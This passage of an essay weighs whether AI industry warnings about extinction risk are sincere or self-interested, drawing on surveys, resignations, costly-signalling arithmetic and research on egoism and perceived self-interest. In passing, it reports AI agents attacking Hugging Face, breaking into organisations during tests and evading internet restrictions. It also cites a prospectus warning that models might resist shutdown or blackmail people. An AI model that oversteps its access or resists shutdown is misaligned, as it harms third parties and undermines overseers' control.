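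The low response rate is a more obvious weakness, because worried people may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2023 survey, looked for this problem by comparing how different groups of researchers responded. This can show that one profession or country replied more often than another, but not what those who didn't reply think about extinction.

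In the worst case, if everyone who ignored the survey's latest invitation would have given a figure below 10 per cent, the share of worried researchers would drop from 51 per cent to about 4 per cent of those invited. About 760 published researchers would still have given a figure of 10 per cent or more, and a financial interest in Anthropic's share price cannot explain all of their answers.

A cynic can look for other rewards. AI Impacts has received grants from Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy, which also supports the Tarbell Center, so the question Wilcox asks about journalism applies here too. But anyone can check the survey's wording for bias. Status is a poor explanation for the answers, since AI Impacts does not publish respondents' names beside them. Self-selection remains the strongest objection, and a follow-up survey of people who ignored the first invitation would help to answer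 it.

Jobs and grants probably push most AI researchers towards enthusiasm for their field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A slowdown would hardly improve their career prospects, though some may work on other kinds of AI and hope for more of the funding.

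AI models' answers are poor independent evidence, even though the models have no salaries or shares. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was also 10 per cent. In 18 per cent of their explanations the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks they were probably repeating what people had already written. Counting their answers as further support would mean counting some of the same researchers twice.

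### Hinton and Bengio

Astral Codex Ten uses Hinton and Bengio as examples of experts without ties to a major AI company. This has been true of Hinton only since 2023, when he left Google after about ten years. According to Prospect, he resigned to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 50 per cent. Leaving was probably a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for a younger employee, since he was 75 and said he was getting too old for technical work.

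Bengio stayed a professor in Montreal while his former students and colleagues went to work for technology companies. He began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Two years later he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn, who had also led Anthropic's first funding round. Because this money came after his warnings, a cynic who says that Bengio now has funders to please can better explain why he might keep his opinion than how he formed it.

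Prospect's essay suggests a subtler reward, arguing that people in the AI industry treat the technology as dangerous precisely because it is the product of their own special genius. Someone who spent decades developing neural networks, the method behind today's AI, may enjoy believing that the technology is powerful enough to end the world, but may also hate believing that their life's work could kill their grandchildren. LeCun, who also spent decades on neural networks, does not accept that his work is so dangerous.

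Outsiders cannot tell how much of a person's warning comes from vanity and how much from fear. Hinton explains his warnings by saying that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and that its recent progress changed his mind. This fits when he began to warn, but so would a wish for a new public role after retirement.

### What it costs to warn

A sacrifice can be better evidence than a statement. The economist Michael Spence explained why in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Education can help employers tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as good workers find it easier.

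Suppose a high-salary job is worth $100,000 more to a worker than a low-salary one. Each year of study costs a good worker $20,000 in money and effort, and a bad worker $40,000. If employers pay the high salary to anyone who has studied for three years, a good worker spends $60,000 to gain $100,000. A bad worker would have to spend $120,000 and so doesn't bother. Employers can then use the degree to identify good workers. If they asked for only two years, bad workers would study too, because they could gain $100,000 for $80,000, and employers could no longer use the degree to distinguish them from good workers.

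A costly signal is an act that shows conviction because an insincere person would lose more than they gained by it. Suppose the publicity from quitting an AI company is worth $1 million to anyone, and quitting means giving up $2 million in shares. An insincere person would lose $1 million overall. Someone who sincerely fears AI might value the freedom to warn people at another $1.5 million, and would come out $500,000 ahead. If the publicity were worth $3 million, the insincere person would quit too, and a listener could learn little from the resignation.

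Daniel Kokotajlo's case is close to the $2 million example. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which could have cost him $2 million, according to Astral Codex Ten. After a public outcry over the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares.

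He therefore appears not to have lost the shares in the end, but the strength of the evidence depends on what he expected when he refused. A cynic would have to suppose that he foresaw OpenAI's retreat, or expected to gain more than $2 million worth of fame and donations. Starting a non-profit is an unlikely way to earn that much. At a hypothetical salary of $200,000 a year, he would need ten years' pay to replace the shares, and he could probably have earned more by staying. His refusal is good evidence that he believed what he was saying, though it doesn't show that he was right, since people have made greater sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

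### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. The journalist Karl Bode takes a far less flattering view, writing that researchers start warning the public only "after years of making a ton of money" (Bode, 2026, *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*).

Coxon described his finances to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios. He left Anthropic after four months with no vested shares, because employees had to stay for six months before any shares became theirs to keep. He still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

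"Gave up his equity" is thus true of shares he expected to receive, but he didn't hand back any he already owned. Nobody appears to have published how many he would have received. The amount also depends on whether one counts the whole grant or only the next instalment. Suppose an employee has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, with the first $500,000 vesting after six months. An employee who leaves after four months loses the $500,000 that was two months away, and the chance to earn the other $3.5 million by staying for the full four years. "Millions" may be a fair description of the whole grant, but it would greatly exaggerate the first instalment.

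The timing makes the sacrifice more convincing. Coxon's first shares would have vested in early November, and Anthropic listed on the 19th of that month. If he had wanted money and attention, he could have waited two months, collected those shares and given the same warning as a former employee. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their shares vested. Bode's complaint about late warnings applies more to them than to Coxon's time at Anthropic, though Coxon had also spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI.

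Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His OpenAI shares could still give him a reason to damage a competitor, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what pressure might lead it to do later. Someone inventing a scandal would probably have claimed more, though the admission also limits his testimony, since he was not reporting misconduct he had witnessed at Anthropic.

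His resignation announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, and that attention could help him sell a book or raise money for a charity. He couldn't have counted on such a response, because few resignations attract one. How he uses the attention in the next few years will be better evidence of his motives than guesses about what he hoped for.

Bode's main objection to Coxon and his colleagues is that they lack the experience to predict human extinction. He does not accuse them of lying. He says they "got spooked by their own card tricks" and that some of their alarm about cyberattacks is genuine. Even if Coxon had given up all his money, that would not have answered the objection about experience.

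### The pauses of 2026

Companies can make sacrifices too, and several did in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into real organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI suspended most work in which its most capable models used tools.

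OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Delaying a major model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which is a lot to pay for publicity, particularly for news that the company can't fully control its product. Most people also learned of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report, while a publicity campaign would more naturally have started with an announcement. But companies sometimes leak flattering news, and a delay can look like admirable restraint.

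Legal caution is a more serious rival explanation for the pauses. A company whose agents have just attacked another company can expect lawsuits, and releasing a model that ignores its limits would invite more. A car maker that finds a fault in the brakes will delay the launch without believing that its cars could cause human extinction. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI and Anthropic take their agents' misbehaviour seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies' leaders expect extinction.

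Internal documents could help separate the explanations. If engineers asked for a pause and managers agreed before the lawyers or the press office got involved, precaution would be the most likely reason. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would probably restart as soon as its lawyers were satisfied, even if its engineers were not.

### A broken pledge and a continuing race

The cynics' strongest evidence is how the companies act when caution would hurt their business. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

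A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until the time comes to keep it. Anthropic dropped its pledge as competition intensified, which showed that outsiders had been wrong to treat it as a firm commitment. The same month, it gave $20 million to Public First Action. A company could do both out of sincerity, because it thinks that stopping alone is useless and that rules for everyone would work, or out of self-interest, because it wants a reputation for safety without the risk of falling behind.

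The six-week training delay that Amodei disclosed after the listing doesn't prove that Anthropic puts safety before its market position. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic clearly had the best models available again, at least for the time being (thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he was right, Anthropic could delay training without much harm to that position. A long delay while a rival was ahead would be far better evidence.

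Altman's public tone has also closely followed OpenAI's circumstances. It had already softened during 2023, and in a September 2024 essay about the coming age of AI he specified only one downside, disruption to jobs. By then OpenAI was raising billions of dollars. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had caused a public scandal, he agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. He may have changed his mind both times because of what he learned about AI. Notes or messages from 2024 would show whether he had become less worried in private or only in public.

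Companies that warn about AI also keep racing to build it. Their usual defence is that if they stopped alone, less careful people would build it instead. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to RMF24's Polish report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he said people at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build AI themselves despite the risk.

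The defence makes sense if one company's departure would hardly change the danger. Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if his company stays in the race and 21 per cent if it leaves, because the race would lose its most careful competitor. He could be terrified and still carry on, but nobody can check these estimates.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. He thinks the companies could stop unilaterally and that they exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down. His remarks appear in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 per cent and said he would resign if he didn't believe his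 work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

These interviews show that some employees share the fears in Amodei's essay, but not how many. Palisade found people through its own contacts and admits that the sample is unrepresentative.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. American investors can sue a company, and the people who sign its prospectus, over important false statements or omissions. Before the filing, the website The State of AI had argued that Anthropic had faced unusually few consequences for discussing existential risk, and that it would have to write down the risks in a document with legal consequences.

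Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Associated Press, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Boston 25 News). It adds that models might resist shutdown, or even blackmail people to keep themselves running (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

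The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus takes up 93 of 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put it at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus.

But legal liability weakens this as evidence of sincerity. A company is much more likely to face a lawsuit for omitting a risk that comes true than for including one that doesn't, so its lawyers will list almost anything. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. Including a sentence about extinction does Anthropic little harm and might protect it in a later lawsuit.

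Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in its prospectus. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". Yet in September Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If Anthropic thought that fear attracted investors, the prospectus was the place to emphasize the danger.

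This weakens the theory that warnings are a pitch to shareholders, but it does not reflect well on Anthropic, which used stronger language with the public than with prospective investors. Lawyers' habits may explain the difference, since lawyers dislike dramatic prose and must describe even a global catastrophe as a risk to the business.

Mowshowitz also identified a direct conflict between the prospectus and Amodei's essay. Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as one of his two reasons for slowing down. In the prospectus, Anthropic makes it the core of its business plan and says the company will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also warns investors there that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

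Anthropic's contracts also make it harder to slow down. The company has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. A company that expected to slow down might have kept more freedom to do so, but someone who believed that only a leading company could make AI safer might still have signed.

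Each of the main cases allows a sincere reading and a self-interested one, and further evidence could favour one over the other:

| Test | Case | Reading as sincere | Reading as self-interested | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before incentive | Amodei's 2013 debate and 2017 plan for cooperation | He has held the same fear since before Anthropic existed | He now uses an old fear to help his company | Whether his warnings follow new evidence about AI or Anthropic's commercial needs |
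| Belief before incentive | Altman's 2015 blog post and emails | He feared AI and wanted careful people to build it | He used fear to attract Musk's money | Private messages from before he approached Musk |
| No company stake | AI Impacts survey | Many researchers are worried without owning AI shares | Worried people were keener to reply | A follow-up survey of those who ignored the invitation |
| No company stake | Hinton and Bengio | Progress in AI changed their minds | They enjoy the status and attract donors | Whether their fears grew before or after the attention |
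| Cost | Kokotajlo's refusal to sign | He risked about $2 million to speak freely | He expected fame or a change of policy at OpenAI | What he told friends and family before refusing |
| Cost | Coxon's resignation | He left two months before his first shares vested | He wanted attention and kept his OpenAI equity | The size of his grant and how he uses his fame |
| Cost | The 2026 pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra | The companies feared what their models might do | They feared lawsuits or wanted good publicity | Internal records of who asked for each pause, and why |
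| Conduct against words | Anthropic's dropped pause pledge | Stopping alone would not make AI safer | Caution had become too expensive | Whether Anthropic ever accepts a long delay while a rival leads |
| Conduct against words | Altman's softer tone from 2023 | He became less worried | Alarm no longer suited a growing company | Private statements from the same period |
| Conduct against words | Anthropic's prospectus | It disclosed the danger to investors | It played the danger down to sell shares | Earlier drafts, and what executives told large investors in private |

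## The claim that everyone acts from self-interest

Much of what AI companies and their employees have done could be sincere or self-interested. Some cynics see no need to weigh the evidence case by case, because they believe self-interest explains everything people do. On this view, Coxon must have had a selfish reason for leaving Anthropic, even if nobody has found it yet. If self-interest did explain everything people do, and if that gave us a reason to distrust what they say, it would be the best support for grade 3 of the cynical view.

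### Reasons for general suspicion

In *Freud and Philosophy* (1965), the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur called Karl Marx, Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud masters of suspicion. Descartes could doubt almost everything except his own thinking, but these three doubted that people understand even their own thoughts. Marx explained ideas about law and religion by the class interests they served, Nietzsche explained Christian morality by the resentment of the weak, and Freud explained dreams by wishes that people had hidden from themselves. If any of them is right, Amodei could examine his motives, find only concern for humanity, and still be mistaken about why he warns people.

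A hidden motive needn't be selfish. In Marx's account, a worker who has absorbed his employer's ideas may act against his own interests, and Freud's patients often made themselves miserable. Ricoeur also wanted readers to combine suspicion with a willingness to learn from what they were reading.

Economists have a more practical version of this claim. Public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped to found with *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), assumes that politicians, officials and voters pursue their own goals in politics as they do when they shop. A minister may want a bigger department because it brings more staff and status, whether or not the public needs it. Stigler's account of how industries acquire regulation uses similar reasoning.

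This assumption is especially useful for designing institutions. David Hume wrote in 1741 that people who design a government should assume every man is a knave, although he thought this was "false in fact". A bank makes all its cashiers count their tills because it can't tell in advance which would steal. Karpf's call for government oversight of AI companies makes sense for the same reason, even if everyone at Anthropic is honest. But the bank's rule isn't evidence that any particular cashier has taken money.

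Public choice theory also has trouble explaining why people vote. If a voter would gain $10,000 from her candidate's victory and has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, voting is worth a tenth of a cent to her. The wear on her shoes from walking to the polls would cost her more than that, yet well over 100 million Americans vote in presidential elections. Some theorists replied by adding the satisfaction of doing one's duty to the voter's gains. This makes voting rational again, but only by counting a sense of duty as a form of self-interest.

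The writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue more broadly in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people hide selfish motives from themselves because this makes it easier to hide them from others. As evidence, they cite behaviour that doesn't fit its official purpose. In an experiment that the RAND Corporation began in the 1970s, American families with free health care used about 45 per cent more of it, measured by cost, than families who had to pay most of the bill, but on average they were hardly any healthier. Simler and Hanson conclude that people use medicine partly to show that they care about one another.

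One could easily tell a similar story about AI safety. A donor to Nadia's charity may want to prevent a catastrophe and also enjoy seeming more far-sighted than other rich people. Simler and Hanson don't claim that people have only hidden motives, and they advise readers to look for such motives in themselves before accusing anyone else.

Hanson had drawn the same limit in an earlier essay, *The Cynic's Conundrum* (2005). He called it "clearly false" that people have only low motives, but found a lot of truth in the idea that low motives explain much of what people do and that people claim better motives than they have. He also asked why some people sneer at the motives of others. Cynics would like us to believe they do it because they have higher standards or see more clearly than the rest of us, but their own view of human nature should lead them to conclude that they are belittling people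 who have done better than they have. By that reasoning, Altman's complaint about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" was itself marketing for OpenAI.

### Whose desire and whose benefit

Psychological egoism is the thesis that every human action ultimately aims at the agent's own benefit. It is much stronger than the claim that people are often selfish, because a single exception would refute it. The usual argument for it is that people always do what they most want, and so always serve themselves.

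Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered this argument in sermons he published in 1726. People act on their own desires, but those desires can be about someone else, as when a father wants his daughter to pass an exam. An egoist may say the father really wants the pleasure of seeing her pass. Butler would reply that the father wouldn't feel this pleasure unless he already cared whether she passed, just as food gives little pleasure to someone who isn't hungry.

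Butler also pointed to people who ruin themselves to take revenge on an enemy or to help a friend. He wrote that calling this self-love is "not the language of mankind", and that if we did, we would need another word for the cool calculation of what will benefit us.

The philosopher Elliott Sober found a gap in Butler's argument. Someone may want food only because they expect to enjoy eating it. Butler therefore shows that people want things other than their own pleasure, but not that they want those things for their own sake. The father might care about his daughter's exam only because her failure would make him unhappy.

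In his essay *Psychological Egoism* (1958), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg retold a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish. When they passed some piglets drowning in a slough, he had the driver stop, ran back and lifted them out. His companion asked where the selfishness was, and Lincoln said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg replied that Lincoln could lose his peace of mind over the piglets only because he already cared what happened to them.

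Feinberg also objected that egoists often protect their thesis by changing the meaning of "selfish". At first the word has its ordinary meaning, putting one's own advantage before other people's. When someone mentions a soldier who dies to save his friends, the egoist answers that the soldier was doing what he wanted. In that sense every deliberate act is selfish, and we no longer learn anything about people from the thesis. We would still have to distinguish the soldier from a man who sacrifices his friends to save himself.

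Stretching the term "self-interest" this way also makes it useless as a reason for distrust. When Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, he expected it might cost him about $2 million. A defender of the claim can say he did it to keep a clear conscience. But someone who would give up $2 million for a clear conscience is unusually unlikely to lie for money, so self-interest of this kind is a reason to trust him.

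Even if psychological egoism were true, it wouldn't help a listener decide whom to believe. If everyone acts from self-interest, so do the people who give accurate warnings and the engineers who check bridges. A listener therefore can't use self-interest alone to tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones, and needs to know whether a particular speaker benefits more from telling the truth or from hiding it.

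### Experiments on empathy

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson tested whether people ever help others for the others' sake. In 1981 he and his colleagues asked 44 female students to watch another young woman, Elaine, receive what looked like painful electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape, but the students thought they were watching her live. After two rounds of shocks, they heard her say that a childhood accident with an electric fence had left her especially afraid, and the experimenter asked whether they would take her place.

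To vary how much empathy the students felt, the researchers told some of them that Elaine's values and interests were similar to theirs, and others that they were very different. They also told half of the students that they could leave after the first two rounds if they didn't take her place, and the other half that they would have to go on watching. The table gives the share of students who offered to swap:

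| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

A student who wanted only to end her own discomfort should have left when she could. Most who thought Elaine was different from them left. Those who thought she was similar usually offered to take the shocks anyway, which suggests they wanted to help her. Each group had only 11 students, so the difference in the first column is between two helpers and ten.

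Egoists have several replies. Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder pointed out in a 2010 review that leaving the room might not have ended the students' distress, because they might have expected to keep thinking about Elaine. The students could also have helped to avoid guilt or to feel like good people. Batson's team tested the last of these motives by letting some participants learn that the victim had escaped the shocks without their help. Those who felt empathy were about as pleased as when they had rescued her themselves, which they shouldn't have been if they wanted to feel like good people for helping.

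Robert Cialdini and his colleagues suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987 they gave some participants a harmless drink and claimed it would hold their mood steady for a while. Those participants helped less, since helping could no longer make them feel better. Batson's team then told some people to expect a film that would cheer them up whether or not they helped, and found that those who felt empathy still helped. In 1997 Cialdini's team offered another explanation, that people help those they feel close to because they see part of themselves in those people.

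These experiments have made the simplest egoist explanations much less plausible, but they can't rule out every explanation an egoist might think of later. They also involve one person suffering in front of someone who could help, which is very different from a warning about billions of people and a danger that may never arrive. So they don't show whether Amodei or Bengio is acting out of concern for others. Cialdini did, however, make a prediction that could have turned out false, which cynics about AI rarely do.

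### A motive for every outcome

When an AI company releases a powerful model, critics can say that it put profit before safety. When it withholds one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Mythos, they can say it is advertising how powerful the model is. Either explanation may be right in a particular case, but a critic who always uses one or the other will think the company is greedy whatever it does.

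People have explained calls to slow down in two opposing ways. Weiss-Blatt and Serazio think that talk of danger brings in investors. An essay in Breakthrough Journal describes another suspicion, that the companies want to slow down because they have spent huge sums on a race none of them can win. Its two authors doubt that AI threatens humanity, but they complain that such "corporate conspiracies" have drawn attention away from careful work on the risks.

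A company can want both more money from investors and lower costs, but these motives would lead it to behave differently. If Anthropic wanted to escape the cost of the race, it is hard to see why it would sign huge computing contracts, and its muted prospectus is hard to reconcile with a wish to impress investors with the danger. Someone who switches between the two explanations can avoid accounting for either fact.

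The philosopher Karl Popper noticed the same flexibility in the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained a great deal by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Adler's followers saw this fit with every case as a strength, but Popper thought it meant that no case could support the theory.

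Some arithmetic shows why a cynic can't count both outcomes as evidence. Imagine that she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a company cares only about profit and a 40 per cent chance that it also cares about safety. She expects a company of the first kind to hold back a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time, and one of the second kind 70 per cent of the time. Before she knows what the company will do, she should therefore expect it to hold the model back 40 per cent of the time:

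0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%

If it does hold the model back, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that it cares only about profit to 12/40, or 30 per cent. If it releases the model, the chance rises to 48/60, or 80 per cent. Weighted by how likely each outcome was, these two results average out to the figure she started with:

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%

The average works out this way for any numbers. If a release would make her more suspicious, holding the model back has to make her less so. If she instead thinks a greedy company is more likely to hold a model back, as a publicity stunt, then a release should reassure her. If she becomes more suspicious either way, she should have been that suspicious before she heard what the company did.

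The theologian John Henry Newman described how this feels to the person under suspicion. In January 1864 the clergyman and novelist Charles Kingsley wrote that truth for its own sake had never been a virtue among the Roman Catholic clergy, and cited Newman, a famous convert, as support. When Newman protested, Kingsley published a pamphlet asking how he could know that Newman's next answer wouldn't be another trick.

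Newman replied in his *Apologia Pro Vita Sua* (1864) that Kingsley was "poisoning the wells", because he had taught readers to distrust any defence before they heard it. If Newman answered with passion, they would think he was pretending to be innocent. "If I am calm, I am thereby detected as a smooth hypocrite," he wrote. If his answer was convincing, they would take it only as proof that he was clever.

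Coxon is in a similar position. He left before his first shares vested, so people can say he wanted attention. If he had waited for the shares, he would have been one of the researchers Bode accuses of speaking up only after getting rich. If he had stayed and kept quiet, he would have been profiting from a technology he believed could kill everyone.

Telling readers that Amodei owns shares in Anthropic before they read his essay doesn't poison the well, as long as the essay could still persuade them. Newman himself wrote a detailed history of his religious opinions instead of asking readers to trust his word, and he included letters from the time so that people who had known him could say where he was wrong.

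A testable version of the cynical view has to rule something out in advance. For example, a cynic could predict that nobody will ever find:

1. private messages in which company leaders express as much fear as they do in public
2. a company that accepts a long delay for safety while a rival is ahead
3. a founder who sells all their shares, gains nothing else from the danger and goes on warning about it
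4. a survey with a high response rate in which researchers with no stake in AI companies are as worried as the companies' own staff

Sutskever's 2016 email about unsafe AI already counts somewhat against the first prediction. Nobody has yet reported a delay like the one mentioned in the second. If any of the predictions failed, that wouldn't prove that every warning is sincere, but a cynic who had made them would have to become less confident.

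Anthropic's defenders can likewise make anything the company does fit their view. When it releases a model, they can say that a careful company has to stay among the leading developers, and when it holds one back, they can praise its caution. They could even present its decision to drop its promise to pause as a realistic way to protect the world. They too should say in advance what Anthropic would have to do to change their minds.

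### How much self-interest shapes opinion

Miller and Ratner (1998), in *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, concluded that people expect self-interest to influence others much more than it does. In one study, they asked students whether they would give blood with and without payment, and how many of their fellow students would. The students overestimated how much difference the money would make. In another, people overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers disagreed about restrictions on smoking.

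In *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (2021), Brick, Fillon and colleagues repeated both studies with 800 Americans and 799 British people, having published their plans beforehand. Participants again overestimated how much payment influences blood donation (d = 0.59 and 0.57 in the two samples). The effects were larger for smoking policy (d = 0.75 and 0.84). People who cared more about others' needs made the same mistake as everyone else.

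These are strong results by the standards of social psychology, but the blood donation study measured only what people said they would do. Agreeing on a questionnaire to give blood takes no time and doesn't hurt. If people exaggerate their generosity, those who expected payment to matter more may have been partly right about who would turn up to donate.

The political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed decades of American opinion research in 1990 and 1991. They defined self-interest narrowly, as a policy's near-term effects on the material well-being of a person or their family. Self-interest in this sense usually had little effect on people's opinions. People without health insurance were not much more likely than others to want a national health scheme, and white parents whose children might be bused to a racially mixed school were hardly more opposed to busing than other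 white adults. Party loyalty, ideology and racial attitudes predicted people's answers much better.

Sears and Funk found exceptions when people had a lot at stake and could easily see how a policy would affect them. For example, Californian homeowners who expected large savings from a property tax cut were more likely to support it, and smokers were more likely to oppose smoking restrictions.

Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban disputed this in *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014). They objected that many earlier researchers compared people with the same party or ideology, even though people may choose a party because it serves their interests. If so, such a comparison hides the effect of self-interest.

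Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of poor voters and 40 per cent of rich voters support a left-wing party, and that 90 per cent of its supporters, rich or poor, want higher taxes on the rich, but only 20 per cent of everyone else does. Then 76 per cent of the poor want these taxes, compared with 48 per cent of the rich. But among the party's supporters, rich and poor are equally likely to want them, and the same is true among everyone else. A researcher who compared only people with the same party loyalty would conclude that income makes no difference. If people inherit their party from their parents, however, the researcher is right to take party loyalty into account.

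Weeden and Kurzban also count social status and family life as interests, along with money. They argue, for instance, that people who have more casual sex tend to support legal abortion because restrictions would burden them more. This broader definition makes their theory more realistic, and a survey could still refute its predictions. But each addition to the list of interests brings the theory closer to the claim that Feinberg's soldier was selfish because he did what he wanted.

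The exceptions that Sears and Funk found fit Amodei better than their general rule does. His fortune depends on Anthropic, and he can hardly overlook that, so surveys of ordinary voters are not good evidence that money doesn't affect him. But the Californian homeowners knew which result would save them money, whereas a warning about AI could help or hurt Anthropic. The general rule is more relevant to academics and members of the public. If it holds for AI, their political outlook and the people they trust probably explain their views better than what they own does.

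Miller later suggested that people's belief that everyone acts from self-interest affects how they talk. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) discusses Miller's idea that this belief is a pseudo-scientific folk theory that many people accept. Someone who volunteers at a hospital mainly because she wants to help may say that she does it to get out of the house, because she expects others to find a selfish reason more sensible. Her listeners then have more evidence that people are selfish. Amodei may have done something similar when he answered Sacks by saying that harming start-ups "makes no sense for us".

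### Seeing more self-interest than there is

People also overestimate how biased others are. Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide up responsibility for things they had done together, and to guess how others would divide it. In the video game study, as described in *I'm Not Biased… You Are!*, a Colby College student blog post, players expected their teammates to claim more responsibility for what had helped them win than for missed shots and lost lives. On average, people in these studies expected more of this bias than others showed.

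People seem to attribute financial motives in particular to others more readily than to themselves. Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, cites a survey of 486 Americans preparing to apply to law school. Of these, 64 per cent said they wanted to be lawyers because the law appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12 per cent thought this was true of their peers, and 62 per cent thought their peers wanted to be lawyers for the money.

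Heath then tested whether people would make this mistake when they could win money for accuracy. He asked 74 business students in Chicago to rank eight reasons for valuing a job, four of them external, such as pay and job security, and four internal, such as learning new things. The students also predicted how their classmates and Citibank's managers and customer service staff would rank the reasons. They could win $10 if their predictions were accurate enough.

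Only 22 per cent of the students ranked an external reason first for themselves, but 85 per cent expected the customer service staff to do so. The students as a group predicted that the staff would rank pay first, but the staff ranked developing their skills first and pay seventh out of eight. 12 per cent of the students won the $10, whereas 62 per cent would have won if they had assumed that everyone else was like them.

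In a later study at Citibank, employees made the same kind of mistake about typical colleagues, and they expected even a friend on their own team to care more about external rewards than they did. In both studies, Heath compared predictions with what people said about themselves, so if the customer service staff cared more about pay than they admitted, the students were less wrong than they appeared. Heath checked whether people were only giving themselves more admirable motives than others, and found that this could not explain the whole pattern.

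Another of Heath's findings may help explain suspicion of AI safety researchers. When students disliked a classmate's job, they expected the classmate to care more about external rewards than they did themselves, but they expected hardly any difference when they liked the job. Someone who thinks research on AI catastrophe is a waste of time may find it hard to imagine why anyone would do it without being paid well.

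Evidence of generosity doesn't necessarily correct such assumptions. In *No Good Deed Goes Unquestioned* (2011), Clayton Critcher and David Dunning found that people who learned that a kind of selfless behaviour was common began to see it as more self-interested. The researchers also calculated how much self-interest people should see in an act, given their existing beliefs. People saw the expected amount in selfish acts but too much in selfless ones. In a final study, participants read about real philanthropists, and those who spent longer thinking about why the philanthropists gave took a more cynical view of their motives.

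These participants didn't look equally hard for selfless motives behind selfish acts. A reader who wonders why Coxon really resigned could do the same. Searching for selfish motives will usually turn up a few possible ones, and each may make the sincere explanation seem less likely even if the reader has learned nothing new about him.

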